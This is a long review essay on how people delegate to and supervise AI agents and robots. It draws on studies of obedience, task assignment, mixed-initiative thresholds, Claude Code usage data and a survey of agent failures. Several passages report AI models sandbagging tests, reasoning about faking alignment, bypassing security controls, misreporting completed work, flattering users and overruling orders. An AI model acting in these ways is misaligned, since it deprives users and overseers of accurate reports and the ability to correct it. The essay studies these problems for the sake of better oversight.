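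Dessein also found that keeping a right of veto usually makes the person who delegates worse off, unless the conflict is extreme. An agent that fears a veto may propose what the client will accept instead of what it knows to be suitable. This seems to be only a limited argument against requiring an AI agent to get approval before it confirms a booking, because the agent in the hotel example always knows the best choice. A veto there can protect the client only against the agent's bias, while in practice approval also catches mistakes, such as a booking for the wrong month.

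The case for delegation in this model depends on the agent being unwilling to tell the client all it knows. If the agent could and would report everything at no cost, the client could choose x directly, and delegation would have no advantage. Deimen and Szalay describe another setting in which advice and delegation lead to the same outcome, because the better-informed party gets its way whoever has the formal authority.

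It is no longer safe to assume that software has no bias and will report honestly. *Trust and Delegation* (Miller, 2014) said that machines had never intentionally misled a supervisor about whether they were following instructions. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) cites later experiments in which language models deliberately underperformed on tests or reasoned about pretending to share their trainers' aims. These were controlled settings, and the paper, written by Google DeepMind researchers, says most current agents arguably have no hidden agenda. If an agent does report honestly, the main remaining reason to delegate is the time it takes to read its reports.

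### When a robot should disobey

The travel agent knows the best choice but wants something else. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied the reverse. Their robot wants whatever its user wants, but it doesn't know what that is and has to learn it from the user's orders. The user knows but sometimes gives the wrong order. The probability of an order a is proportional to

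exp(Q(a)/β),

where Q(a) is how much the user would value the result and β measures how erratic the user is. When β is close to 0, the user almost always gives the best order. When it is very large, the orders are almost random.

Suppose a traveller values an aisle seat one unit more than a window seat, and β is 1. The traveller orders the aisle seat 1/(1 + e^−1), or about 73%, of the time, so an obedient robot books the wrong seat on the other 27% of flights. A robot that has learned the preference from many earlier orders ignores the mistaken 27% and books the aisle seat every time, which is worth an extra 0.27 units per flight on average. Milli and colleagues call this gain the autonomy advantage.

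"Should Robots be Obedient?" (Milli et al., 2017) proves that a robot with a correct model of its user can always do better than an obedient one if the user is fallible. Its advantage is largest with very erratic users, although it learns their preferences more slowly because their orders reveal less.

A wrong model can reverse the result. Suppose the traveller sometimes chooses a middle seat to sit beside a nervous child. If the robot's model leaves out travelling companions, the robot treats these orders as mistakes and moves the traveller away from the child. In simulations, robots that lacked a relevant feature disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than if they had always followed orders. Robots with irrelevant extra features were more obedient than they needed to be but still did better than robots that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many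 features over one with too few.

They also proposed a way for the robot to detect that its model is missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders unconditionally and checks, for each one separately, whether its model can explain why anyone would give it. A good model can nearly always explain a single order, so if this one often fails, the robot should keep obeying. Robots that used the test did better when features were missing and no worse when none were.

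The study modelled its users as equations and measured only how much they valued the robot's choices. Real travellers might resent a robot that overruled them on a quarter of their flights, even if it was right each time. The model also leaves out the obvious option of asking, "Did you mean the middle seat?" A question takes the traveller a few seconds to answer and gives the robot a chance to learn about the child. Milli and colleagues advise that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow an order, but should err towards obedience until their models are better.

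### Calling plays

Users can choose a level of control between detailed orders and complete freedom. Miller, Parasuraman and others designed an interface called Playbook, named after the books of set moves that sports teams learn. A play is a short name for a goal and a range of acceptable ways to reach it. In American football's "Hail Mary", for example, several players run far down the field and the quarterback throws a long pass to one of them. The receivers can take many different routes, but if the quarterback keeps the ball and runs, the play is not a Hail Mary, even if it gains ground.

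A captain can call the play and leave the rest to the team, tell four players exactly where to run, or change the plan by telling the quarterback to fake the pass. More detailed instructions take more time and effort, and the captain can decide each time how much direct control is worth having. With a fixed level of automation, the amount of control is set in advance.

Short instructions work because teammates share unstated assumptions. Miller points out that no captain has to tell the players not to shoot their opponents. Machines have few such assumptions beyond those engineers build in, like a rule that a drone returns to a set point if it loses its signal. Miller wants a delegation system to use this background knowledge to question orders, for example by warning a pilot before starting a play that would leave an aircraft short of fuel.

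*A flexible delegation-type interface enhances system performance in human supervision* (Parasuraman, Galster and colleagues, 2005) tested a simple version of Playbook in a computer game called RoboFlag. Players supervised a team of up to eight simulated robots that tried to capture the flag of an equally large opposing team. Depending on the experiment, players could call plays, manually send robots to particular points, or do both.

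In the first of three experiments, the delegation interface raised the success rate and shortened missions when players could not predict whether the opponent would attack or defend. In the second, players did best when they could switch freely between plays and manual control, but reported a slightly higher workload. The third compared eight interfaces that differed in how abstract a command could be and whether it could go to one robot or several. Flexible interfaces worked better with four robots, but the advantage disappeared with eight robots.

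Delegation thus improved performance most when players could take back some control. Deciding whether to call a play or steer by hand took extra effort. With eight robots, players may have had too little time to make good use of the choice.

### When a robot assigns the work

In RoboFlag, the person decided what each robot should do. Gombolay, Gutierrez and colleagues tested what happens when the robot makes such decisions for the people (*Decision-Making Authority, Team Efficiency and Human Worker Satisfaction in Mixed Human-Robot Teams*, 2015). Each of 24 participants worked with a mobile robot and a human assistant to assemble a Lego model from eight kits of parts. The people could fetch and build kits, but the robot could only fetch them. Two workers could not use the same station at once, and the team had to finish each kit within ten minutes of starting to fetch it.

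Everyone worked under three arrangements. In one, the participant assigned all the tasks. In another, the participant chose their own tasks and the robot assigned the rest. In the last, the robot assigned everything. The robot put the tasks in order in all three, so only the power to assign them changed. The average times were:

| Who assigned the tasks | Planning (seconds) | Assembly (seconds) |
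|---|---|---|
| Participant | 315 | 582 |
| Participant and robot | 108 | 564 |
| Robot | 30 | 520 |

Having the robot assign everything saved 347 seconds compared with having the participant do it, and 285 of those seconds came from faster planning. The participants were doing the planning on paper for the first time, so practice might have narrowed the gap. They also gave themselves 11% to 12% more work than the robot gave them.

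Participants in a study by Gombolay and colleagues were most willing to work with a robot again when it assigned all the tasks, though the researchers had expected them to prefer sharing the decision. One participant called planning for three workers "a headache", but another wrote that there was "something soul-sucking about taking the thinking away from the workers." Some wanted the robot to assign the tasks but let people override it if they became bored or overwhelmed.

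In a second experiment, a person played the robot's part and pretended to plan with pen and paper, while the same software did the planning. Participants felt that this person understood, trusted and respected them more than the robot did. But their opinion of the robot improved more than their opinion of the person when each was given more authority. The robot may have impressed them because they did not expect it to be able to organise a team.

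These results are good evidence that people do not always value control over their work for its own sake, but they come from students and young professionals who spent 90 minutes in a laboratory with no job at stake. Tomašev and colleagues describe a worse case, in which software assigns work to ride-hailing drivers and logistics workers, sets their targets and enforces rules. A growing number of studies link such systems to stress and worse jobs. The Lego robot had accurate estimates of how long each task would take and worked toward the team's goal, whereas a company's software may be minimising the company's costs. The experiment did not test how the team would have coped with a bad assignment.

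### Choosing which cases to hand over

People often delegate single cases to an AI system rather than the whole job. *Human Delegation Behavior in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) describes people assigning a case to the AI when they believe it will do better or be more efficient than they would. A radiologist, for example, might keep some scans and pass others to the AI. This works only if people can tell which cases they are likely to get wrong.

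Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2019), in *Cognitive challenges in human-AI collaboration*, compared people and an AI system as delegators. The task was to choose the right label for each of 100 photographs from ten possibilities. Some people worked alone, and others could pass any photograph to an image classifier after learning its overall accuracy. The classifier could also pass photographs to people, and did so whenever its confidence fell below 71.7%, the average accuracy of people working alone. Participants earned five cents for each correct answer, whether it came from them or the classifier.

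| Who labelled the photographs | Correct labels |
|---|---|
| People alone | 71.7% |
| People who could delegate to the AI | 74.0% |
| AI alone | 77.0% |
| AI that could delegate to people | 87.0% |

Being able to delegate did not significantly help people, who would have done better to delegate every photograph to the AI. Delegating to people improved the AI's result by ten percentage points, bringing it close to the 89.9% that a perfect division of the work would have achieved. Even people who were worse than the AI overall usually improved its results, because they recognised some photographs that it did not. Only three of the 146 pairs did worse than the AI alone.

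People delegated sensibly when photographs were fairly easy, passing on fewer as they became easier. But they passed on only about 18% of the difficult ones, however difficult these were. To find out why, Fügener and colleagues tested another 453 people, who rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. The researchers advised one group to delegate whenever their certainty was below 4. For another group, the program did this automatically. The first group was 1.9 points more accurate than people who received no advice, but this difference was not statistically significant. The second group was 2.7 points more accurate, which was just significant. Neither group did significantly better than the AI alone.

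People followed the advice and still gained almost nothing, so reluctance to use an algorithm explains little of the problem. Fügener and colleagues conclude that people lack metaknowledge, or knowledge of what they know. Still, when people without advice chose to label photographs themselves, their accuracy rose from 43% at the lowest certainty to 87% at the highest. But a rule based on certainty would never have sent the AI the 13% they got wrong at the highest certainty. A later version, *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, also concludes that the combination improves only when the AI delegates to people.

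The researchers calculated the results of the AI's delegation afterwards. The people paired with it had labelled all 100 photographs, and the team counted their answers only for those the AI would have passed on. Nobody did a job made up entirely of cases the machine could not handle, which might be tiring or dull. The AI also had unusually good metaknowledge, with an average confidence of 76.9% and an accuracy of 77%. Tomašev and colleagues note that current AI models are prone to overconfidence even when they are wrong. An AI agent that reported 95% confidence in every answer would never delegate under the rule that worked well here.

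### Who should decide what is delegated

The experiments support letting a machine divide up a team's work, or decide which cases to pass to a person, if its estimates are accurate, but not letting it decide how much authority it has. A robot with a gap in its model of the user may be confident in the very cases where it should obey, so it cannot be the only judge of when to overrule someone. The user, or someone acting for the user, needs to set the goal and the limits.

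Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that could guide this choice. One is how hard the result is to check. A user can delegate a mathematical proof to an agent they do not trust, because a program can verify the proof, but open-ended research requires a trusted agent or expensive oversight. Another is whether the effects can be reversed, which is true of drafting an email but not of sending it. A third is how much success depends on taste, since someone who wants a compelling logo will have to look at several attempts. On the trip to Leeds, the agent could choose freely among refundable tickets but would ask before buying a non-refundable one.

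Within such limits, an agent can decide for itself when to ask, and it should ask when the expected gain outweighs the interruption. Suppose it is 60% sure that it has found the right train, the traveller would be right 72% of the time, and a mistake costs €50. Asking would prevent 12 mistakes per 100 cases on average, saving €6 per question. That justifies a short message but probably not a half-hour conversation. The calculation is reliable only if the 60% is accurate, so someone has to compare the agent's confidence with its results.

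Tomašev and colleagues worry that agents will carry out too many instructions without asking. They borrow the term "zone of indifference" from research on organisations, where it means the range of orders a subordinate follows without thinking them over. For a current AI system, this range includes almost anything that does not trigger a safety filter. When agents pass a task from one to the next, a small misunderstanding can travel down the whole chain. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want agents to challenge an ambiguous request, or ask a person to confirm it, even when no rule forbids the request.

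More questions also mean more work for the person who answers them. Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can reliably oversee without becoming too tired, and they expect the answer to depend on the task. RoboFlag players lost the benefit of a flexible interface somewhere between four robots and eight, but those robots needed attention every few moments, and an agent that works on a report for two hours needs much less.

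Their proposal is a framework and does not show that agents built this way would do better. *Safe Bilevel Delegation (SBD)* (2026) addresses one part of it, the rule a system of several agents should follow when it transfers authority during a task. It proposes letting the system learn the rule, along with a way to divide responsibility for an error among the agents in a chain.

*Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) proposes turning the user's limits on an agent into a digital credential. The agent's owner issues the credential, which names the agent and permits it to do certain things for a set time. The owner can revoke the credential early if the agent misbehaves. This stops the agent from buying another ticket but does not refund one it has already bought, so the owner still has to notice the problem in time.

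## Supervising an agent by stepping in

Researchers define an intervention as an exceptional user action that changes what a running automated process is doing. For example, an owner might revoke an agent's credential to stop an activity that would otherwise continue. Because an agent keeps running whether or not anyone is watching, its interface has to help the user notice when something needs to change and change it quickly.

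### Interfaces for exceptions

Schmidt and Herrmann (2017), in *Intervention User Interfaces*, describe how design changes when users give commands only in exceptional cases. They start from the granularity of control, which is the number of actions a user must take to get a result. Someone parking an ordinary car checks the situation every 100 to 500 milliseconds and corrects the steering, speed or braking. With parking assistance, the driver only picks a space and starts the procedure. With an autonomous car, the driver gets out and the car finds a space by itself. If parking takes 30 seconds, the driver of the ordinary car has between 60 and 300 chances to correct a mistake, while the driver of the autonomous car has none unless the car has a way to intervene.

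Suppose the autonomous car heads for a space that its owner wants to leave free for a visitor. The owner needs to overrule that one choice without parking the car by hand. Schmidt and Herrmann argue that designers can give a system more autonomy if users can step in like this, because nobody then has to plan for every exception. The user keeps a little control and uses it to supply what the system doesn't know. Müller also began from the fact that nobody can foresee everything, but concluded that people should give up control.

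Old controls can become ambiguous when the machine is also acting. If a passenger presses the accelerator of a self-driving car, the car should presumably go faster. When the passenger lifts their foot, they might want the car to slow down or to go back to choosing its own speed.

It can also be unclear how long a change should last. A passenger who steers the car down a different road one morning may be avoiding roadworks, which calls for a one-off change, or going to a new job, which calls for a reconfiguration that alters what the car does from then on. If the car confuses the two, it will either keep avoiding the road after the roadworks end or make the passenger correct it every morning. Schmidt and Herrmann report that truck drivers regularly cause accidents because they switch off the automatic distance-keeping system and forget to switch it back on. They want the effect of an intervention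 to be limited in time, and they suggest that repeated interventions could prompt the system to reconfigure itself.

They propose six design principles, which they derived from Shneiderman's well-known rules for interfaces:

- Automated behaviour should not surprise users, and they should understand how it will develop.
- The interface should show, without getting in the way, how users can intervene.
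- Users should be able to explore interventions safely, for example by previewing the result.
- Users should be able to reverse the effects of both the system's actions and their own interventions.
- The system should need as little attention as possible.
- The interface should make clear how the person and the machine share control and responsibility.

This list keeps much of direct manipulation, especially predictability and easy reversal. The principle that the system should need little attention is new, and it conflicts with the others. A car that announces every lane change exhausts its passengers, but without announcements they have no chance to object. Schmidt and Herrmann call this the feedback dilemma. They don't resolve it, and they propose the principles without testing them on users.

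### When to act, ask or wait

An agent can spare its user some interventions by judging when to involve them. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) gives a rule for this and applies it in the scheduling program Lookout. When a user opened an email, Lookout estimated from the text how likely they were to want to arrange a meeting. It could then open the calendar and fill in an appointment, ask whether the user wanted one, or wait.

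The best choice depends on that probability and on how good or bad each outcome would be. Horvitz measures the outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1. The values below are only an example:

| What the program does | If the user wants an appointment | If the user does not |
|---|---|---|
| Acts | 1 | 0 |
| Asks | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Waits | 0.5 | 1 |

A question is slightly worse than doing the right thing straight away, but much better than doing the wrong thing. If p is the probability that the user wants an appointment, the expected values are

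act: p
ask: 0.9p + 0.8(1 − p) = 0.8 + 0.1p
wait: 0.5p + 1(1 − p) = 1 − 0.5p.

Waiting and asking are equally good when 1 − 0.5p = 0.8 + 0.1p, which gives p ≈ 0.33. Asking and acting are equally good when 0.8 + 0.1p = p, which gives p ≈ 0.89. The program should therefore wait when p is below 0.33, ask when it is between 0.33 and 0.89, and act when it is above 0.89. At a probability of 0.6, asking is worth 0.86, waiting 0.70 and acting 0.60.

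The threshold for acting falls when mistakes are easier to undo. In the table, an unwanted appointment is worth 0, but it might be worth 0.5 if the user can delete it with one click. The expected value of acting then becomes 0.5 + 0.5p, and the program should act when p is above 0.75. If undoing is so easy that an unwanted appointment is worth 0.75, asking is never the best choice, and the program should act when p is above 0.33. An "undo" button can therefore reduce the number of questions more than a better guess about what the user wants.

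Questions are also more disruptive when the user is busy. If being interrupted lowers both values for asking by 0.2, asking is again never the best option, and the program should act if the probability that the user wants help is above 0.67 and otherwise wait. But Horvitz points out that an unwanted action also does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which pushes the threshold for acting back up. Lookout therefore also learned how long people spent on messages of different lengths before they wanted help, and waited that long before stepping in. When it could not tell which day a message referred to, it displayed only the likely week.

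The rule treats each decision separately, which makes it less suitable for an agent that takes many steps. Suppose an agent takes ten actions, and each has an independent 90% chance of being what the user wants. Each action clears the 0.89 threshold, but the chance that all ten are right is 0.9^10, or about 35%. An agent should therefore also stop to check when small doubts have built up, even if it is fairly sure of the next step.

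### Consulting a busy person

A system that asks a person for help must also choose when to ask and how to word the request. Air traffic control researchers have proposed a design called the reduced autonomy workspace, in which a highly autonomous system consults its human partner when it reaches a decision it can't make alone.

In their example, the software detects that two aircraft will pass too close together. The most efficient solution is to turn one of them slightly to the right, but this would bring that aircraft closer to the neighbouring sector than the rules permit. Only the human controller can arrange an exception with that sector's controller. A left turn would also be safe but would make the flight longer.

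The software presents the problem as the controller would think of it, as a choice between keeping to a rule about sector borders and flying a more efficient route. If it displayed just the flight paths and the proposed heading, the controller would have to work out why it was asking. The software calculates the last moment at which a turn to the right would still work, subtracts a fixed time for the controller to think, and looks for a quiet moment before then to ask. If there isn't one, or the controller doesn't reply, it turns the aircraft left.

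Unlike an alarm, the consultation can therefore go unanswered with some loss of efficiency but no loss of safety. Its designers leave emergencies to alarms and backup procedures. The same approach could suit an AI agent that works overnight, which could continue with the option that is easiest to undo and have a short question ready in the morning.

The design depends on a system that can estimate both the person's workload and the limits of its own ability. The designers illustrated the idea with a scripted simulation, which shows how the timing would work but not whether controllers would make better decisions.

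### How people supervise a coding agent

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) provides evidence from real work. Anthropic develops the Claude models and sells Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software. By default, users must approve each action Claude Code takes, but they can switch on auto-approval and can interrupt the agent at any time.

The researchers linked the records of interactive sessions and compared users with different amounts of experience. They could not read the sessions for privacy reasons, so they had Claude classify the tasks and the reasons for stopping. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full auto-approval in roughly 20% of them. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Interruptions also became more common, rising from 5% of turns (a turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops) among people with about 10 sessions to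 around 9% among more experienced users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs, so they have little reason to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something needs to change. This closely resembles the move from commands to interventions that Schmidt and Herrmann described. If experienced users had simply stopped paying attention, they should have interrupted less often.

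The agent also initiated some of the supervision by stopping to ask questions. Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and on complex tasks it stopped to ask more often than users interrupted it. When it stopped, it was to offer a choice between approaches in 35% of cases and to get approval before acting in 11%. This suggests that the agent can recognise its own uncertainty to some extent, though Anthropic notes that it may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

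These figures describe how people supervise but not how well, because nobody counted the mistakes that users failed to notice. An interruption also doesn't necessarily mean that the user caught a mistake. In 32% of cases, users interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections, in 17% because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% because they already had enough help to continue alone.

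The comparison between new and experienced users has other weaknesses. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication the following February had averaged about five a day. These users probably differed from casual users from the start, and people who disliked the agent may have left before gaining much experience. Experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, which need more correction. Software is also unusually easy to supervise because the user can run it to see whether it works, while a lawyer who delegates a contract has no equivalent test.

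The evidence on performance is encouraging but indirect. Among Anthropic's staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Claude Code was improving during those months, so people may have intervened less because the results were better, rather than the other way around.

Anthropic's data from other companies' agents are less reassuring about hard tasks. Humans were involved in some way in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones, and both figures are upper estimates. People may find it impractical to follow a long chain of steps, but an agent also has more opportunities to go wrong on such tasks.

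### Expertise and approval fatigue

A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), examined what users contribute when they step in, using about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from some 235,000 people. On average, users made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the work.

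Claude also rated each user's expertise in the task, which is different from their ability to program. An accountant who has never written code but knows exactly which rules a script must follow can count as an expert. One instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions on average, compared with 5 for a novice. By the strictest measure, 15% of novices' sessions succeeded, compared with 28% to 33% of sessions at the intermediate level and above.

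Expert users also recovered more often when sessions ran into trouble, reaching verified success in 15% of them, compared with 4% for novices. Novices abandoned 19% of their troubled sessions without producing any code, while everyone else abandoned 5% to 7%. Knowing the subject seems to help people recover from an agent's failures, even if they could not have done the technical work themselves.

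The size of the effect is uncertain because Claude judged both expertise and success from the same transcripts. One sign of expertise was that the user corrected Claude more than Claude corrected the user. A session that went badly for other reasons could therefore make its user look like a novice. Anthropic compared sessions of similar kind and value, which rules out some explanations but not this one.

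A typical session has about four turns, and each instruction sets off around ten actions, so a user who approved every action would answer about 40 requests per session. People who receive that many may start to approve them without reading them, a problem known as approval fatigue. The rise in auto-approval that Anthropic found could reflect growing trust, growing fatigue or both.

Anthropic opposes rules that would require approval for every action, arguing that they would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits." The argument is plausible, although the company has a commercial interest in agents that need fewer interruptions. Researchers could test it directly by hiding a few harmful requests among harmless ones and counting how many of the harmful ones people approved as the total grew. If people caught most of the harmful ones in the first ten requests but few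 in the last ten, a system that asked for approval less often might be safer.

### Failures that users may not see

People who supervise by intervening can only correct what they notice. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) studied what they call delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way its user did not expect. For example, an agent might rewrite files unrelated to the task or report a change it never made. Trying and failing to solve a coding problem does not count, because the problem is the agent's ability rather than its conduct.

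The team collected 163,487 posts from eight Reddit communities, mostly about coding and language models. They listed 23 types of failure by reading a sample of posts and using a language model to search for types they had missed. The model then found 4,367 posts that described at least one of these failures. The posts most often described agents that kept running without making progress (15.4% of the failures described), ignored an explicit instruction (13.0%), departed from the expected plan (11.5%) or misreported what they had done (10.3%).

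These percentages measure what people post about, not how often agents fail. Mittal and colleagues surveyed 73 experienced users and found that the most widely experienced failures were not the ones people posted about most. Agreement bias, in which an agent gives in to its user against the evidence, made up only 1.4% of the failures described on Reddit, but 15 of the 17 people who rated it in the survey had experienced it.

 

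In the survey, each participant read short scenarios about five of the 23 types and rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice. Between 14 and 17 people rated each type. Participants tended to expect the more serious failures to be harder to notice (rank correlation −0.61). They rated bypassing a security control the most serious, at 4.24 out of 5, and taking a consequential step without asking was also among the serious failures they expected to miss. They rated asking too many questions among the least serious, at 1.93.

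The correlation may partly reflect unfamiliarity. People who had experienced a failure rated it as less serious and easier to notice than people who had only imagined it. Only 5 of 17 raters had seen an agent bypass a security control, and only 1 of 14 had seen one expose private information. Rare failures could seem more serious and harder to notice because most raters were guessing. The survey also recorded opinions about how noticeable failures were but didn't test whether people would notice them. Still, the pattern is plausible because an agent that bypasses a control leaves less on the screen than one that flatters its user.

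This weakens the reassuring interpretation of Anthropic's figures. Experienced users could interrupt often and still miss the most important failures, because they interrupt in response to the ones they can see. They also can't rely on the agent's account of its work. One Reddit user found that an agent had left one of 15 files unchanged but reported changing it. A survey participant had learned to inspect the code changes before accepting them instead of trusting the agent's summary.

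Planning a task with the agent could make some failures easier to spot. Mittal and colleagues cite research on "co-planning", in which the agent shows its plan before it starts, and suggest rehearsals that let the user preview a whole task. A user can review one plan more carefully than 40 separate actions. But a plan helps only if the agent follows it, and one Reddit user complained, "I approve the plan, then it quietly does something else." Mittal and colleagues therefore also want interfaces to group an agent's actions by goal while it works, and to provide evidence such as screenshots afterwards. They did not build or test such an interface.

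### Regret when the work is good

Users can also object to something an agent did well. Pochampally, An and Chen (2026), in *Assistant or Actor?*, call this delegation regret, meaning that a user regrets an action they would not have authorised, even if the agent made no mistake. They had 20 computer science students complete five tasks with OpenClaw, an agent that can read files, run commands and send messages. After each task, the students rated the result, their trust in the agent and how much they wanted it to ask before acting, from 1 to 5:

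| Task | Success | Trust | Wanted it to ask first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check an assignment before submission | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

The agent sent the email without showing it to the student first, and all 20 students named this as a risk. Checking the assignment had higher stakes, but students could look at the agent's answer before using it. Pochampally and colleagues conclude that high stakes alone do not make people want to approve an action first, and that this probably depends on whether the action is irreversible and visible to others.

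The researchers acknowledge that the email task differed from the others in several ways. It also had the lowest success rating, so some of the lost trust may have come from the quality of the email. The students answered a question about the most confusing or risky part of each task, which invited them to mention risks. The agent also used a test account. The ratings are good evidence that these students wanted a preview, but weaker evidence about how much people regret real emails.

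One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have waited for a person to review the text. The student had authorised sending an email before seeing what it said. Horvitz's rule gives the right answer only if the probability refers to the exact action. The agent could be 99% sure that the student wanted to send an email but only 70% sure that they would approve of this wording. With the example values above, it should then ask. It could also hold the email for a minute so the student could cancel it, which would make a mistake less harmful if the student was watching.

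The students' wish to approve actions is compatible with the developers' growing use of auto-approval. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of the actions in its data from other companies' agents as irreversible, and a programmer can usually undo a change to a file. An agent that let routine edits through and stopped before sending anything would suit both groups. But the students also wanted to know about small actions. Eight of the 20 said they were surprised that the agent had saved a schedule as a file without telling them.

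### Written rules on initiative

AI developers have begun to write down when their models should take the initiative. OpenAI does this in its *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how it wants its models to behave. The document ranks instructions by authority, with the company's fixed rules first, then its adjustable rules, instructions from developers who build on the model, instructions from users, and finally defaults that context can override. A model should follow an instruction unless it conflicts with a higher-ranked one, is replaced by a later one, or appears to be a mistake.

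The document gives the example of a user who says "clean up my desktop" and an assistant that deletes all the files. To avoid this, the model should consider which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask when appropriate. It should take extra care with actions that are hard to reverse, such as sending an email or deleting a file. In March 2026, OpenAI added that a model working as an agent should fill in details that its instructions leave out, while carefully controlling its effects on the world.

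OpenAI replaced that version in October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the new version makes faithfulness to human intent its foundation and explains how a model should use past conversations and memories to work out what people want. It also adds defaults for supporting people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves.

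Anthropic similarly says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous, and it urges other developers to do the same. Anthropic puts more emphasis on the model's awareness of its own uncertainty, whereas OpenAI's rules give more detail on whose instructions count. Both leave the model to weigh the burden of a question against the harm of a mistake, a comparison that Horvitz's rule makes with explicit numbers.

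Written rules don't guarantee the behaviour they describe. OpenAI acknowledged in the 2025 version that its released models did not yet fully reflect the document.

The rules also have to settle cases where reasonable people would disagree. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in philosophy and practice, but objects that many of its new examples have obvious answers and give little guidance on difficult cases. The student's email is a difficult case because an agent that sends it follows a clear instruction, while one that stops to ask respects a wish the student expressed only afterwards.

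## Feeling in control

Psychologists call the experience of causing an action and its effects the sense of agency. It differs from actual control, which depends on what the person can change. The student who told an agent to send an email controlled whether it went out, but probably did not feel in control of its wording. People can also feel more control than they have. Coyle, Moore and colleagues (2012) note in *I did that! Measuring Users' Experience of Agency in their own Actions* that people bet more when they start a gamble themselves than when someone else starts it, although the odds are the same.

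Research on computers often conflates having control with feeling in control. Shneiderman's rules for interface design, for example, appeal to users' desire for "the sense that they are in charge". Bennett, Metatla and colleagues (2023), in *How does HCI Understand Human Agency and Autonomy?*, reviewed 161 papers from 32 years of research. Eighty dealt only with what people could do, 46 dealt only with what they experienced, and few explicitly distinguished the two.

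### Measuring the feeling

The simplest way to measure the sense of agency is to ask people how much control they felt they had. But their answers can reflect what they know happened as well as what they felt. Someone who has watched a machine do all the work will probably report little control, however much they felt. *The experience of agency in human-computer interactions* (Limerick, Coyle and Moore, 2014) therefore separates the feeling of agency, which is immediate, from the judgement of agency, which is a conclusion about who did something.

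Researchers often measure the immediate feeling of control through intentional binding, the tendency to judge one's own action and its effect as closer together in time than they were. In one method, a person watches a clock whose hand goes round every 2.56 seconds, presses a button at will and hears a beep a quarter of a second later. The person then reports where the hand was at the press or at the beep. Researchers compare these reports with those from trials in which the press caused no beep or the beep came without a press.

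When Coyle and colleagues tried this with 18 people, participants perceived the button press about 7 milliseconds later than in the comparison trials and the beep about 36 milliseconds earlier, for a total binding of 43 milliseconds. The total rose to 109 milliseconds when people tapped their own arm instead of a button. A quicker method is to ask people to estimate the interval between the action and the beep. Shorter estimates count as stronger binding.

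Researchers disagree about what binding measures. Binding disappears when something else moves the person's finger, which suggests it depends on acting voluntarily. But people also show some binding when they watch someone else act, so it may partly reflect a belief that one event caused the other.

Binding can also conflict with what people know. Limerick and colleagues describe an experiment by Obhi and Hall in which participants pressed keys alongside a hidden partner to cause a tone. With a computer partner, participants showed no binding even when they knew they had caused the tone themselves. Bergström et al. (2022) consider it unclear whether objective measures and people's own reports capture the same sense of control. Binding is also best established for intervals under a second, so it is a poor guide to whether someone feels in control of an agent that works overnight.

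### When automation weakens the feeling

Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, used both measures in a flight simulator. Their 13 participants came from the French aerospace laboratory but had no particular expertise in flying. Whenever another aircraft blocked the route, the participant or the computer had to choose a new heading, enter it and engage it. The researchers automated these steps one at a time:

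| Level of automation | Chooses the heading | Enters it | Engages it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | Person | Person | Person |
| Second | Computer | Person | Person |
| Third | Computer | Computer | Person |
| Highest | Computer | Computer | Computer |

A message reported 0.75 to 2.25 seconds later whether the manoeuvre had worked, and participants estimated the delay. They also rated how strongly they felt they had caused the manoeuvre. With each increase in automation, the estimated delays grew longer, which indicates weaker binding, and the ratings fell. The two measures were strongly correlated (−0.84 on average), though each participant's correlation was based on only four pairs of numbers.

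Participants pressed the same button at the first three levels, so pressing it cannot explain the differences between them. Choosing the heading and entering it seem to have contributed to the feeling of causing the result. The highest level is harder to interpret because participants had no button press to time and judged the delay from a light and a sound.

Coyle and colleagues found that people's sense of control dropped at a threshold, rather than steadily, as software gave them more help. In a second experiment, 24 people moved a mouse to either of two targets while software pulled the cursor towards the nearer one. Hitting a target caused a beep after a short delay. On average, people judged the delay 17 milliseconds too short without help and 16 milliseconds too short with mild help, but 10 milliseconds too long with medium help and 5 milliseconds too long with strong help. Only the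 step from mild to medium help made a significant difference.

People's comments suggest they noticed even the mild help, so noticing it did not by itself weaken their sense of agency. But the drop of 26 milliseconds was small compared with the variation between people, and the researchers did not ask anyone to rate their control. They also designed the software to pull towards the wrong target only rarely, so they did not test what happens when help goes wrong.

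### When help strengthens the feeling

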